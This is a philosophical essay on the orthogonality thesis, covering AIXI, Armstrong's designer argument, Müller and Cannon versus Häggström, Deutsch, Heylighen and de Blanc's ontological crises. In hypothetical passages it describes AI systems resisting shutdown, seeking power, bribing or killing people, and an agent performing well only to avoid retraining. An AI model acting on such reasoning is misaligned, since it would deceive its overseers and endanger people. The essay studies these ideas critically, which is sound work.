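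Sparse rewards cause a different problem. If a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row between two options, an agent that chooses at random will open it about once in a million attempts, and until then it gets no reward to learn from. More generally, Jin and colleagues point out that random exploration can take exponentially long to reach a distant reward. Goals of this kind are much harder to train into an agent by ordinary trial and error than goals where every small improvement earns a reward.

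But the difficulty with sparse rewards is mostly in learning what the goal is, or where to find it. Jin and colleagues' agent has already practised getting to every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, so a reward function that is zero almost everywhere gives it no special trouble. The weak form is unaffected, and so is the strong form, because a person paid to open the lock without knowing the combination would face the same million possibilities. Sparse rewards matter more for Dung's premise about reward functions, as he acknowledges.

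### AIXI, an agent for any reward signal

Reward-free exploration still covers only one environment at a time. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that can start in any computable environment without knowing which one it is in. At each step it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*.

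AIXI considers every program that could be producing its percepts. It discards those that contradict what it has seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Then it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step *m*, assuming that it will also choose the best actions later. In symbols, adapted from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, its action at step *k* is:

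argmax<sub>a(k)</sub> Σ<sub>e(k)</sub> … max<sub>a(m)</sub> Σ<sub>e(m)</sub> [r(k) + … + r(m)] × ξ(e(1…m) ‖ a(1…m))

The sums run over possible percepts, and the maxima over possible actions. The last factor, ξ, weighs how plausible the percepts are, given the actions. Up to a constant factor, it is:

ξ(e(1…m) ‖ a(1…m)) = Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

This sum covers every program *q* that outputs those percepts in response to those actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. If two programs that fit everything AIXI has seen are 10 and 20 bits long, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

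This rule does not depend on what earns the reward. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards progress towards it, and that AIXI works for whichever signal it receives. AIXI is also as general as an agent could be, so the objection that a system plays only one game does not apply to it. Armstrong concludes that the thesis seems true in this extreme theoretical case.

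AIXI is a clear example of an agent that can pursue arbitrary patterns in its own percepts, but a less convincing example of one with goals about the world, such as making paperclips. As Ring and Orseau's delusion box illustrates, AIXI maximizes its reward signal rather than what the signal stands for.

### From an ideal designer to a real agent

AIXI cannot exist, because no computer could carry out its calculation. Armstrong answers this problem with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent like AIXI, with the same impossible resources, has some goal *G*, and its task is to design an agent that could exist in our world and would achieve *G*. It would design the most effective agent that physics allows. That agent could exist even though its designer could not, so a highly intelligent agent with goal *G* is possible.

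Someone who denies this for some goal *G* must hold that even a designer with unlimited time and intelligence would fail to design an agent with that goal. Armstrong also treats a whole human society as an agent, and thinks that denying that a society could effectively pursue *G* if it badly wanted to contradicts everything we know about human nature. The motive could come from a powerful being that promises rewards for designing an agent with goal *G* and threatens destruction for failing. The being might also guarantee that nobody would ever switch the agent on, which would remove any moral reason to refuse.

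The argument makes the independence of intelligence and goals look hard to deny, but it doesn't rule out a hidden necessary connection between them. There will always be some best machine for achieving *G*, but that machine need not both be highly intelligent and have *G* as its final goal. If no highly intelligent mind could want paperclips for their own sake, even a designer with unlimited intelligence couldn't build one that did. The designer might instead build a stupid machine that wants paperclips, or a clever one that makes them in exchange for something else.

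The example of the society has a similar gap. People who make paperclips under threat are very capable and pursue paperclips, but their final goal is to survive. Armstrong can reply that the society as a whole acts as if paperclips were its goal, which is enough on a deflationary view. But the society would presumably stop once the threat ended, so paperclips look like an instrumental goal even for the society as a whole. To get from effective pursuit to a final goal, Armstrong needs something like Yudkowsky's strong form, on which wanting paperclips for their own sake adds no difficulty to making them.

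### What is wrong with AIXI as an existence proof

Armstrong's designer must be extremely competent, and AIXI's competence depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or more precisely of universal Turing machine. This choice determines how long each program is, and program length determines AIXI's prior, meaning the weights it gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice can make AIXI almost as unintelligent as possible when judged by another prior. They conclude that this undermines all existing proofs that AIXI is optimal.

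*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes several such priors. With the "indifference prior", AIXI expects a hidden random string to scramble its first actions, so every action looks equally good. If only rewards in that early period count, it has no reason to prefer any policy. With the "dogmatic prior", AIXI expects that departing from some arbitrary policy would probably bring zero reward forever. It therefore follows that policy for as long as it expects more than a very small reward from it, and never gets the evidence that would correct its prediction about the alternatives.

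Such an agent still aims at reward but fails to get it, so AIXI is an example of high intelligence only with a suitable prior. Nothing in these results suggests that the suitable priors favour particular goals. Armstrong can also avoid the problem by using his other ideal agent, a supercomputer outside the universe that advises an obedient agent inside it. The supercomputer already understands the laws of physics, so it doesn't have to discover what kind of world it is dealing with.

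Another defect is that AIXI stands outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating them. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. AIXI also considers only computable environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot consider the possibility that it is part of the world.

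AIXI cannot reflect on its goals, because it cannot rewrite itself and its rule always adds up the rewards without evaluating whether they are worth having. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every general agent, whatever its design, must come to care about human welfare, but not to the narrower claim that every general agent able to examine and change its own goals must do so.

### Putting the agent inside the world

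Some newer versions of AIXI include the agent in the world it reasons about, but this can create a paradox. Suppose a machine asks a perfect predictor whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle is an idealised predictor that can answer at random in borderline cases like this. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so neither output is more likely and the contradiction disappears.

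With such an oracle, an agent can consider environments that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this reflective AIXI is an excellent approach, partly because a procedure can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, though without any sign of when it is close enough. They also studied a simpler variant, joint AIXI, which uses the same rules to predict its own actions and its percepts. It can fail to learn even an environment that only copies its last action back to it, at least if an adversary picks the actions. A small correction to the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

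Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that predict both what they will see and what they will do. These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An ordinary AIXI-style agent playing against an identical copy betrays it. The embedded agent expects its copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates.

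Here, an agent that understands itself better behaves better towards others. Its final goal stays the same, because it cooperates to get more reward for itself and would have no such reason to cooperate with an agent it did not resemble. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, also works out what an ideal predictor can learn when it is one of the possibilities it considers. Her results concern only prediction, so they don't bear on what such a mind would want.

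None of these models shows what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own goals. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would handle repeated self-improvement, because it already has unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky points to "tiling agents", formal models of agents that build successors with the same goals. By early 2017 these included fully reflective agents whose designers could still choose any utility function, although the computing time needed grew roughly doubly exponentially. He argues that an opponent must now claim that people could make such a procedure efficient for an agent that protects all sapient life, but not for one that makes paperclips.

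An opponent could also deny that practical general minds will resemble these models. A tiling agent's designers can give it any utility function because they write that function separately from everything else. A mind that gets its general abilities from training might not have a separate utility function.

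## Why might general intelligence be different?

AlphaZero, BindCraft and AIXI have no way of considering whether a different goal would be better, but people do. A man who has collected stamps for twenty years can decide that it wasn't worth the time and take up nursing instead. A machine with general intelligence, meaning competence across most of the domains that humans handle, could presumably reconsider its goal too. So perhaps great skill is easily combined with an arbitrary goal only in systems too limited to notice that the goal is arbitrary.

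Someone who makes this objection can accept everything the evidence shows about narrow systems. They reject only Dung's inference from those systems to ones that can solve a wide range of real-world tasks.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The most careful version of the objection comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They discuss an argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they reconstruct from Bostrom and others:

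1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a suitable reading of "intelligence", but the readings differ. The first premise concerns general intelligence, because a superintelligence outdoes people in virtually every domain. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis. The argument therefore equivocates, and its conclusion doesn't follow. Although general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the argument still fails, because the second premise would then hold only for that part of what a general mind can do.

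A defender could try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise on this reading, because people can reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, and act on the result. A woman whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could come to think it pointless, and it would be odd if a mind that far surpassed hers in nearly everything could not do the same.

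Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Then the first premise is doubtful, because it is unclear how a system that only looks for means to a given end would get out of control. Nobody is afraid of AlphaZero, for example, even though it is superhuman at finding means to its end.

### Leaving the chessboard

Müller and Cannon attribute AlphaZero's harmlessness to its "frame", the range of things it can treat as relevant to its problem. A chess program's frame is the board. The program has no information about its own hardware or even what the pieces look like, so the only options it can evaluate are legal moves.

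The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it might do better still by weakening or killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer is dangerous only because it can look beyond chess moves and consider the wider world. People do that easily. An adult playing against a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and lose on purpose.

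Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is as the battle changes, and may deliberately lose one battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its view of the problem in this way, they argue, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it would stop before asking whether its own goal is worth pursuing.

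The comparison with a general supports Müller and Cannon less than it first appears to. The general gives up a battle to help win the war, and she looks beyond the battle only for ways to win, never questioning the war itself. This suggests a non-arbitrary limit on what a system considers, since it could consider whatever affects its chances of reaching its goal and ignore the rest. A chess computer could consider its electricity supply, which affects how many games it wins, while ignoring the pointlessness of chess, which doesn't. Müller and Cannon could reply that real generals sometimes ask whether a war is worth fighting, and that nobody has shown how to build a mind with a general's breadth that would never ask.

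### The thoughts of AlphaGo+++

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imagined, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They list fourteen thoughts and say which ones it could have if their opponents' view were correct.

| Thought | Available to AlphaGo+++? |
|---|---|
| It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose | yes |
| It cannot win once someone turns it off | yes |
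| Dominating the world would help it reach its goals | yes |
| Killing all humans would make winning more likely | yes |
| Superior play is a more honourable way to win than bribery | no |
| It bears responsibility for what it does | no |
| Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights | no |
| Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal | no |
| It is better to keep a promise than to break it, other things being equal | no |
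| Stabbing people hurts them, which is a reason not to do it | no |
| Some things matter more than its winning at Go | no |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | no |
| Some goals are better than others | no |
| The most overall utility is better than the least | no |

Only some of the ten supposedly unavailable thoughts, such as the thought that other things matter more than Go, evaluate the goal itself. Others could help a machine pursue its goal. It is a fact that stabbing hurts people, and a machine that planned to manipulate or fight them would need to know it. Even a single-minded Go player could use the thought about consistency, because an agent with inconsistent goals may waste its efforts.

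Defenders of the orthogonality thesis don't have to say that AlphaGo+++ cannot have these thoughts. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion that Müller and Cannon opened about their paper, one commenter replied that an agent can consider any proposition without acting on it. Another asked readers to imagine being trapped in a simulation while everyone they love is held in a secret prison. The prisoners go free if white wins a particular game of Go and are tortured forever if black wins. The other people in the simulation are only unconscious characters. Most readers would bribe black's player without hesitation. They would understand the thought that superior play is more honourable, but it would make no difference to them.

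This thought experiment shows that a general, reflective mind can treat a game of Go as more important than anything else around it. But the imagined player cares about Go only because of the prisoners, so winning is an instrumental goal, as making paperclips is for Armstrong's society under threat. The commenter says the prisoners are there only to help human readers imagine being an agent that cares about nothing except Go. The commenter also says one could simply build such an agent, but whether anyone could is the question in dispute.

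### Would a reflective agent change its mind?

The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote the fullest reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). It goes through four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a strange goal. Müller and Cannon had listed all four and thought that human experience counts against each.

- *It is unable to reflect on its goals.* Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can.
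- *It could reflect on them but doesn't.* He leaves this open. A clever agent will constantly rethink its instrumental goals, but how often it would rethink its final goal may depend on its design.
- *It reflects but never revises its final goal.* He thinks this is nearly right.
- *It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one.* He rejects this too, because in AI research an agent's goal just is what it acts to achieve.

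His case for the third possibility starts from a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal, because switching would lead to fewer paperclips.

Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. It threatens to smash the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts its goal. In return, it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser works out that obeying will produce more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. (An agent that reasons in a way designed to resist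 blackmail might refuse.) Even here, the maximiser changes its goal because doing so serves the old one. Häggström can't think of any kind of reasoning that wouldn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental and sees no equivocation in the argument about extinction.

He also finds an ambiguity in the list of thoughts. A proposition is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is. All fourteen thoughts must be weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but they need not all be strongly accessible, because intelligence partly consists in not believing false things. The more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

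Häggström applies this to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false as long as the killing doesn't change the number of wins, and AlphaGo+++ would reject it because it is intelligent. If the phrase means more suffering than pleasure in the world, AlphaGo+++ can agree that the thought is true and carry on as before, since it doesn't care about suffering.

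On this view, people change their goals because they don't know clearly what they want. Häggström suggests that the closest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser's resolve is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The example fits his argument poorly, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. Reflecting on the goal in this way often fails to change what the addict does, but it sometimes succeeds.

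### Knowing what is right and not caring

Müller and Cannon expect a superintelligence to be good at ethics because it is good at everything. Dung agrees that it might give the best answers yet to the question of what one ought to do, and write the best papers on ethics. But he points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and skill at moral reasoning is part of intelligence. An agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips could understand that it ought to stop and still have no motive to do so.

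Müller and Cannon thought this possibility raised more questions than it answered. They ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation could exist or do harm. The last two questions are irrelevant, because Dung's agent has a strong motive to make paperclips. They also say that an argument that relies on missing moral motivation no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But a brilliant agent that understands morality and pursues paperclips anyway is exactly the kind of agent that is possible if the thesis is true.

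They suggest that one could also defend the thesis by holding that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. The thesis doesn't depend on that claim either. One commenter in the forum discussion firmly believed in moral truths and was willing to suppose that a paperclip maximiser would discover them, but saw no reason why knowing that maximising paperclips is wrong would change what it did.

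Dung still has to explain why people revise their final goals if a superintelligence wouldn't. One of his suggestions is that human final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is doubtful as a general account, because a hunger striker still feels the drive to eat even though it doesn't ultimately determine what she does. His other suggestion is that people may differ from AI systems, whose final goals come from a training process independent of their reasoning.

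### Does the reply assume what it needs to prove?

Dung's second suggestion relies on how engineers train current systems. Those systems are his evidence that goals and reasoning are independent in AI, and the objection is that this evidence may not apply to general minds. So he can't use this evidence to answer the objection without assuming that it does apply.

Häggström's reply has a similar weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. Here he assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending, and he concedes "a bit of circularity". He also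 accepts that most of his reasoning would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls reasoning like Häggström's the "finality argument" and attacks its assumption that an agent's final goal is entirely separate from its understanding of the world. He admits that existing machines seem to fit this assumption. Engineers normally program a self-driving car to reach its destination safely, but they could program it to knock over every stop sign in the area. Totschnig thinks this appearance is misleading, because a general AI understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and that picture changes as it learns. He borrows an example from Steve Petersen, in which a superintelligence has used up all the paper in the universe and everyone who might have clipped it. He asks whether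 a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip if nobody can ever use it.

The agent has to answer that question, and its original instructions may not determine the answer. So a growing understanding of the world could change what an agent pursues, even if the agent never wanted to change its goal. But whichever answer it reaches, the agent still fills the universe with bent wire or usable stationery, and nothing in the example would make it kinder. The example is a bigger problem for the idea that a goal stays perfectly fixed than for the idea that the goal could be almost anything.

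An agent might also have no single final goal by which to judge the others. One commenter described human ethical reasoning as weighing some desires against others, which themselves come from instinct. If that is right, people can criticise a goal because they have other goals to judge it by, which an agent with only one goal would lack. This supports Häggström's argument about paperclip maximisers, but it also suggests that a general mind with many competing drives might revise its goals much as people do. Training can produce competing tendencies even in a narrow system, as it did in the network that navigated mazes to find cheese.

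Müller and Cannon haven't settled whether an agent must hold at least one goal fixed in order to judge anything. They said in the discussion that answering this would take a theory of normative judgement, which they didn't have.

The replies show that if a general agent has a single, settled final goal, greater intelligence by itself gives it no reason to abandon that goal. This answers the claim that a clever paperclip maximiser would obviously see that its goal is senseless and give it up. The replies do not show that a general mind could have such a goal in the first place. The narrow systems cannot show this either, because nothing in them could have made them abandon a goal.

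### Is narrow success a step towards generality?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of the claims made for AI, had a different reason for distinguishing narrow systems from general ones. Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that Dreyfus attacked the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that all work on AI lies along a single line ending in real intelligence, so that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to praising the first monkey that climbed a tree for its progress towards the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle people kept failing to foresee was common sense.

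Dung's sixth step needs something like the premise that narrow and general intelligence are alike in the relevant way, because otherwise a fact about chess programs doesn't support a conclusion about general minds. An existence proof of what chess programs can do doesn't need that premise. If general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what AlphaZero has, and not simply more of it, the similarity has to be argued for separately.

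Mitchell, a computer scientist, warns that the words used to describe AI can mislead. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the names. He recommended calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still tell that it had something to do with understanding. One of Mitchell's examples is a remark by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis that AlphaGo's goal was to beat the best human players. The remark is true on Dung's deflationary view, because it helps people predict AlphaGo's moves. But "goal" can also mean what a person has after deciding to devote her life to Go, and someone who confuses the two senses will overestimate what AlphaGo shows.

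Mitchell also doubts the orthogonality thesis itself. She argues that research on humans suggests intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it isn't clear anyone could separate them. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she gave the opening talk, cautions against assuming that these features are quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need them to some degree.

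That is a fair caution, but it falls well short of showing a connection between intelligence and particular goals. The evidence comes from one species, and even a general mind that needed emotions might have them about paperclips. The machine in Bostrom's example could also know exactly what people would think of its plans and still not share their concerns, so it needn't lack common sense, as Mitchell thinks it must.

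Some of what Mitchell wrote in 2021 depended on limits that later systems have overcome. She listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and said that systems often could not use what they had learned in a new setting. Her examples of the first-step fallacy included the description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". OpenAI later developed that line of models into systems that can write software and converse on almost any subject. The Claude models that designed protein binders worked from the same instructions for every target. GPT-3 therefore looks more like a real first step than an example of the fallacy. Deep Blue still doesn't, because nobody developed it into a system that could do more than play chess.

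These developments weaken the claim that work on particular tasks does not bring AI close to general intelligence. They don't answer Mitchell's doubt that intelligence can be separated from emotions and desires, because a system can become more general without showing whether it could have had a completely different final goal.

### A mind that invents its own aims

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, distinguishes sharply between narrow and general systems in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He argues that a chess program improves by confining its attention ever more narrowly to moves that lead to a fixed goal. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose to lose, to play for the most interesting position halfway through a game, or to invent a new game. In his view, a chess program plays well because it cannot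 think such thoughts. An AGI's objectives would be "ideas like any others", which it would create, criticise and improve as it went along.

If he is right, superhuman chess programs are misleading evidence about general minds, because the feature that makes them skilled also makes them narrow. AlphaZero sometimes let its queen be captured because its goal didn't include winning quickly, not because it had stopped trying to win.

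This is partly a matter of definition. If only a mind that chooses its own aims counts as an AGI, then no AGI has an aim it cannot question. Yudkowsky's reply about the word "intelligence" also applies here. The thesis depends on whether a system that never questions its aim could do everything else an AGI can do.

Deutsch thinks that the more someone restricts a mind's creativity to a single purpose, the worse it becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is that our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, which he attributes to cultures that used reward and punishment to suppress every new idea. That explanation is a conjecture, and even if it is correct, it may not apply to a machine that wanted only paperclips. Our ancestors had other wishes that their culture had to suppress, whereas the machine might have none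 and might welcome any new idea that led to more paperclips.

He doesn't treat a single-minded AGI as impossible. He says it would be immoral to create one that could not help playing chess, and he lists mentally warped or enslaved AGIs among the weapons that civilisation's enemies might use. His view therefore conflicts mainly with the strong form of the thesis, which holds that an agent is no less able to pursue a goal when that goal is fixed and arbitrary.

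Deutsch's distinction has held up better than his forecasts. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes an earlier essay in which he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" towards AGI in six decades. In 2019 he claimed that all the effort that had improved AI had gone into narrowing what it could think about, and that building an AGI would require people to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. Language models became more capable largely by being trained on a very wide range of text to predict the next word, which is a testable objective. Deutsch can still deny that the result is an AGI. More recently, he said that human thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He also agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that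 he would be convinced if a future model solved the problem of quantum gravity and explained why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. That would be impressive evidence of generality, but it wouldn't show whether the same model could have cared only about paperclips.

### A gap in the inference

A reader of an early draft by Armstrong described how the orthogonality thesis could be false even if everything said about narrow systems is true. A machine might be able to improve itself beyond a certain point only if it has "philosophical ability", a knack for solving confusing problems that nobody can state precisely. That same ability might reliably lead any agent that has it to settle on one particular goal. Every agent beyond that point would then have the same goal. The reader thought that we don't know enough about philosophical ability to rule this out. The success of chess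 programs and protein predictors doesn't rule it out either, because they never needed such an ability.

However, this is only a possibility, and reflection alone doesn't make it true. Häggström relays Armstrong's suggestion to picture a changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals, and to ask where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and they all end in the same place if every intelligent mind must discover and obey one complete morality. There are many possibilities in between. Müller and Cannon give reasons to expect that a general mind could move along such a path, but not that all the paths lead to the same place.

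Human beings are poor evidence that goals converge as intelligence increases. One commenter in the forum discussion imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become steadily more intelligent. Each might stay loyal to their own country, because their loyalties came from their history and not from a mistake in reasoning. Anyone who thinks the two must eventually agree has to explain what would bring them to agreement.

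Agreement among superintelligences might not be good for people. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and they think a superintelligence might reach that conclusion. If every superintelligence had to reach it and act on it, the orthogonality thesis would be false and humanity would be in more danger.

To show that the thesis fails for general minds, an opponent has to identify a feature of general intelligence that excludes particular final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, looks for one in how evolution shaped learning around what organisms need to survive. Müller and Cannon show that an agent able to go beyond the game of chess might also question its goal, but they leave open what it would decide and propose no such feature.

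## Which hidden connections have been proposed?

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed five kinds of features that would prevent general minds from having certain final goals. These concern how minds learn, how their concepts change, whether they choose their own aims, what they know about morality, and how they deal with other agents. Narrow systems lack most of these features, so their success can't directly refute the proposals.

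### Does learning need the right values?

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters to a question of fact may depend on each other. If so, moral sensitivity might be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence", in Railton's words as quoted by Dung. Part of Railton's evidence comes from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

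On Dung's reading, Railton argues that systems that become superintelligent would acquire moral abilities by default. He doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. AlphaZero isn't a test of this argument, because it never encountered a situation in which someone could get hurt. Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that an agent can recognise moral considerations without caring about them. This also answers Railton if by moral abilities he means only the ability to recognise such considerations. If he also means being moved by them, the evidence from psychopaths matters more, but it comes from a single species.

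Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, proposes a more specific mechanism in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Animals evolved knowledge and values together, because both helped them survive. An animal's values act as a filter on what it sees, so it notices dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. An agent without such a filter would have far too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. If a language model chose each word of a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers.

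Heylighen concludes that an intelligence flexible enough for the real world can't have a single rigid goal. A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and much else. It would also have to consider how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites creates a risk of rust.

Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because AlphaZero never searches anything like 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. It learned from only the results of its games which few moves to search. The single aim of winning therefore produced the filter, and whatever else AlphaZero learned to look for is only a means to that aim. Heylighen could answer that shortcuts learned in one domain don't obviously carry over to others, which leaves open whether a single aim could teach an agent what is relevant in every domain.

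He also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He says that if someone asks such a model to maximise paperclip production, the probability that it will suggest using human flesh is zero. But he acknowledges that developers have to train these models to refuse requests from terrorists and criminals. They wouldn't need to if the knowledge in human writing always came with decent values. People write about murder and fraud in fiction, history and court reports, so a model that learns from human writing learns about those too.

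In *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Showell asks whether anyone could realistically build a general intelligence with a given goal. So far, no narrow objective has produced a general intelligence. Protein-folding models only predict how proteins fold, and chess engines model only the chessboard. Showell treats each such failure as evidence, usually weak, that narrow training signals are too poor to teach general skills.

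This evidence is hard to interpret because narrow objectives have mostly come with narrow environments. AlphaZero had nothing to learn about except a board and an opponent, so its narrowness doesn't show that a simple score kept it from developing broader intelligence. To separate the effects of the score and the environment, researchers would have to train a system with the same simple score in a much richer environment.

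Language models come closer to such a test. Showell accepts that predicting text has generalised further than most objectives, but says language models are poor at understanding images and acting in physical environments, and uneven even at language. The remark about images is out of date, since leading models in 2026 can interpret them. They can also operate software and carry out long projects, as the Claude models did when they designed protein binders. Heylighen, writing in 2026, credits language models with broad and deep expertise, but also cites early evidence that AI agents still do much worse than people on open-ended research questions.

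Predicting the next word is as simple to state as winning at chess, but a model learns far more from it because the training text covers almost everything people write about. Developers have since added images and many kinds of task to the training. So Showell seems right that general skill needs broad training, but a simple objective can provide that training if the data are rich enough.

None of this shows that the resulting goal must be broad or kind, since different goals can survive the same training, as they did in CoinRun. *The behavioral selection model*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the point to powerful AIs, which could behave in ways that training rewards while having an almost arbitrary long-term goal. For instance, an agent that wanted paperclips might do every task well to avoid being retrained.

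That is a good reply to the idea that broad training dictates the final goal, but it assumes that an agent can acquire a strange goal early enough for training to preserve it. Dung asks whether many different reward functions could each train an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks, and that question is still open. Today's general models don't settle it, because nearly all of them were first trained on human writing.

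### When the goal's terms stop making sense

An agent can also lose track of its goal when it learns a better theory of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its goal is defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and the most basic description may not mention them, it no longer knows what would count as achieving its goal.

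An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal from the old ontology into the new one. He looks for a map φ that gives, for each state *s* in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state *t* in the old one. If U is the old utility function, the new one is:

U′(s) = Σ<sub>t</sub> φ(t|s) × U(t)

To choose φ, he also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and tries to make each model imitate the other. Let T₀ be the old model's probabilities for what happens after some action, and T₁ the new model's. Ideally, for every action:

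ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and φT₁ψ ≈ T₀

Under the first condition, the new model should give the same prediction as translating its state into the old model, predicting what happens next there and translating the result back. The two models should also predict the same observations. A computer searches for the maps that come closest to meeting all these conditions.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the map his program found, what that map does to the agent's goal, and what it would do to a different goal, standing in the second of the four old locations.

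| New location | Old location it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same, because the agent can recognise the end of the corridor in both models. The other goal changes slightly. An agent that cared about one spot now also partly cares about the middle of the corridor, which didn't exist in its old model. The result also depends on the search, which found several different solutions. De Blanc kept the best from ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

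An agent whose goal concerns only its own percepts, such as AIXI, avoids the problem because its possible percepts stay the same whatever it learns about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world. Systems that play board games also avoid the problem. The rules of chess define checkmate completely, so nothing AlphaZero could learn about the game would make the definition unclear.

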